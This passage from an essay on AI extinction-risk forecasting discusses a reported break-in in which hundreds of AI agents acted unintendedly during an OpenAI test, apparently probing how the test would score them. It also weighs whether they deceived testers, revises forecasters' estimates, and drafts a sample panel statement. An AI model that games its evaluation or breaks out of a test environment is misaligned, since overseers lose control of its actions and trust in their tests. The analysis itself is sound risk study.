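Statements from named people don't settle the question either. Chivers reports that Christiano "now sees" a meaningful risk of losing control, which suggests a change, but gives no figure from before or after. Gowers found some aspects of the incident disturbing, but he had started writing about extinction risk before he read about the incident in detail, and he doesn't argue for any particular level of risk. Nobody seems to have published estimates from the same people, answering the same question, before and after the break-in. The institute could do so by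 asking the same experts its spring questions again.

People at both ends can use the incident to support their views. Someone who is worried can point out that hundreds of agents worked together to do something nobody intended. A sceptic can point to the gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures, which better security might fix. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. A sceptic may consider this very different from seeking power, while someone who is worried may see it as an example of how an AI can cause harm while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal.

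The incident did not change Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the estimates. They titled their repost *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. Their position is consistent, because one break-in doesn't give anyone a method for calculating the probability of extinction.

The conditional trees study offers a better test, because its question about deceptive AI was written years before the break-in. The answer is yes if, by 2030, any of these things happens:

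- An AI from one of the top three companies does something unintended, and the resulting inquiry finds that it deceived its developers or may have done so.
- Such an AI does something unintended that causes at least $10,000 of damage, and experts conclude that it was hiding its plans or deceiving people about them.
- A top company reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively.

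The agents' actions were unintended and led to inquiries, so the answer depends on whether the agents deceived the people running the test or hid anything from them. The last condition is much looser, since a company could meet it by publishing a laboratory experiment in which nobody was harmed.

If so, the forecasters' earlier answers imply how much they should revise their estimates. The sceptics had given such an event a 32% chance and said that it would, on average, multiply their estimates by 3.2, which would raise their mean from 0.25% to about 0.8%. The worried experts had given it a 66% chance and said it would multiply their estimates by only 1.1, from about 17% to 18% or 19%, because they had already allowed for most of it, as Carlsmith recommends. The ratio between the two groups' odds would fall from about 80 to 28. These figures are rough because a few people can dominate such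 averages, but a new survey could check them without waiting for the extinction forecasts to resolve.

### A public statement

Harford describes how Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, built a reputation by advertising his successful forecasts, even though his forecasts overall didn't work especially well. A panel should keep all its earlier ranges public, with the date of and reason for each change, so that nobody can advertise only the successful ones.

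Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain clearly what process they used and what evidence they considered. They praise the 2022 tournament for doing so, but think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' figures and publish the totals. The invented panel can't fit all its reasons into a short statement, but it can tell readers where to find them. It might publish something like this.

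| Item | What the panel might write |
|---|---|
| Event | AI causes the death of every human being. We do not count a permanent loss of control that people survive. |
| Deadline | Before 2101, assuming that laws and safety spending stay roughly as they were in 2026. |
| Range | From 0.05% (1 in 2,000) to 80% (4 in 5). These are the lowest and highest estimates we found defensible. Nobody has measured this risk, and we can't say how likely it is that the right figure lies in the range. Our confidence is low. |
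| Method | Nine members with differing views answered privately, exchanged reasons and answered again. We applied the same tests to every estimate and allowed for mistakes in the arguments. The reasons, without names, are in the appendix. |
| Dissent | One member still says one in a million and another says 99%. Both think we allowed too much for mistakes in their arguments, and their replies are in the appendix. |
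| Next review | 1 October 2027, or within 60 days of an inquiry finding that an AI deceived its developers and caused serious damage. Each member has recorded how much such a finding would change their estimate. |
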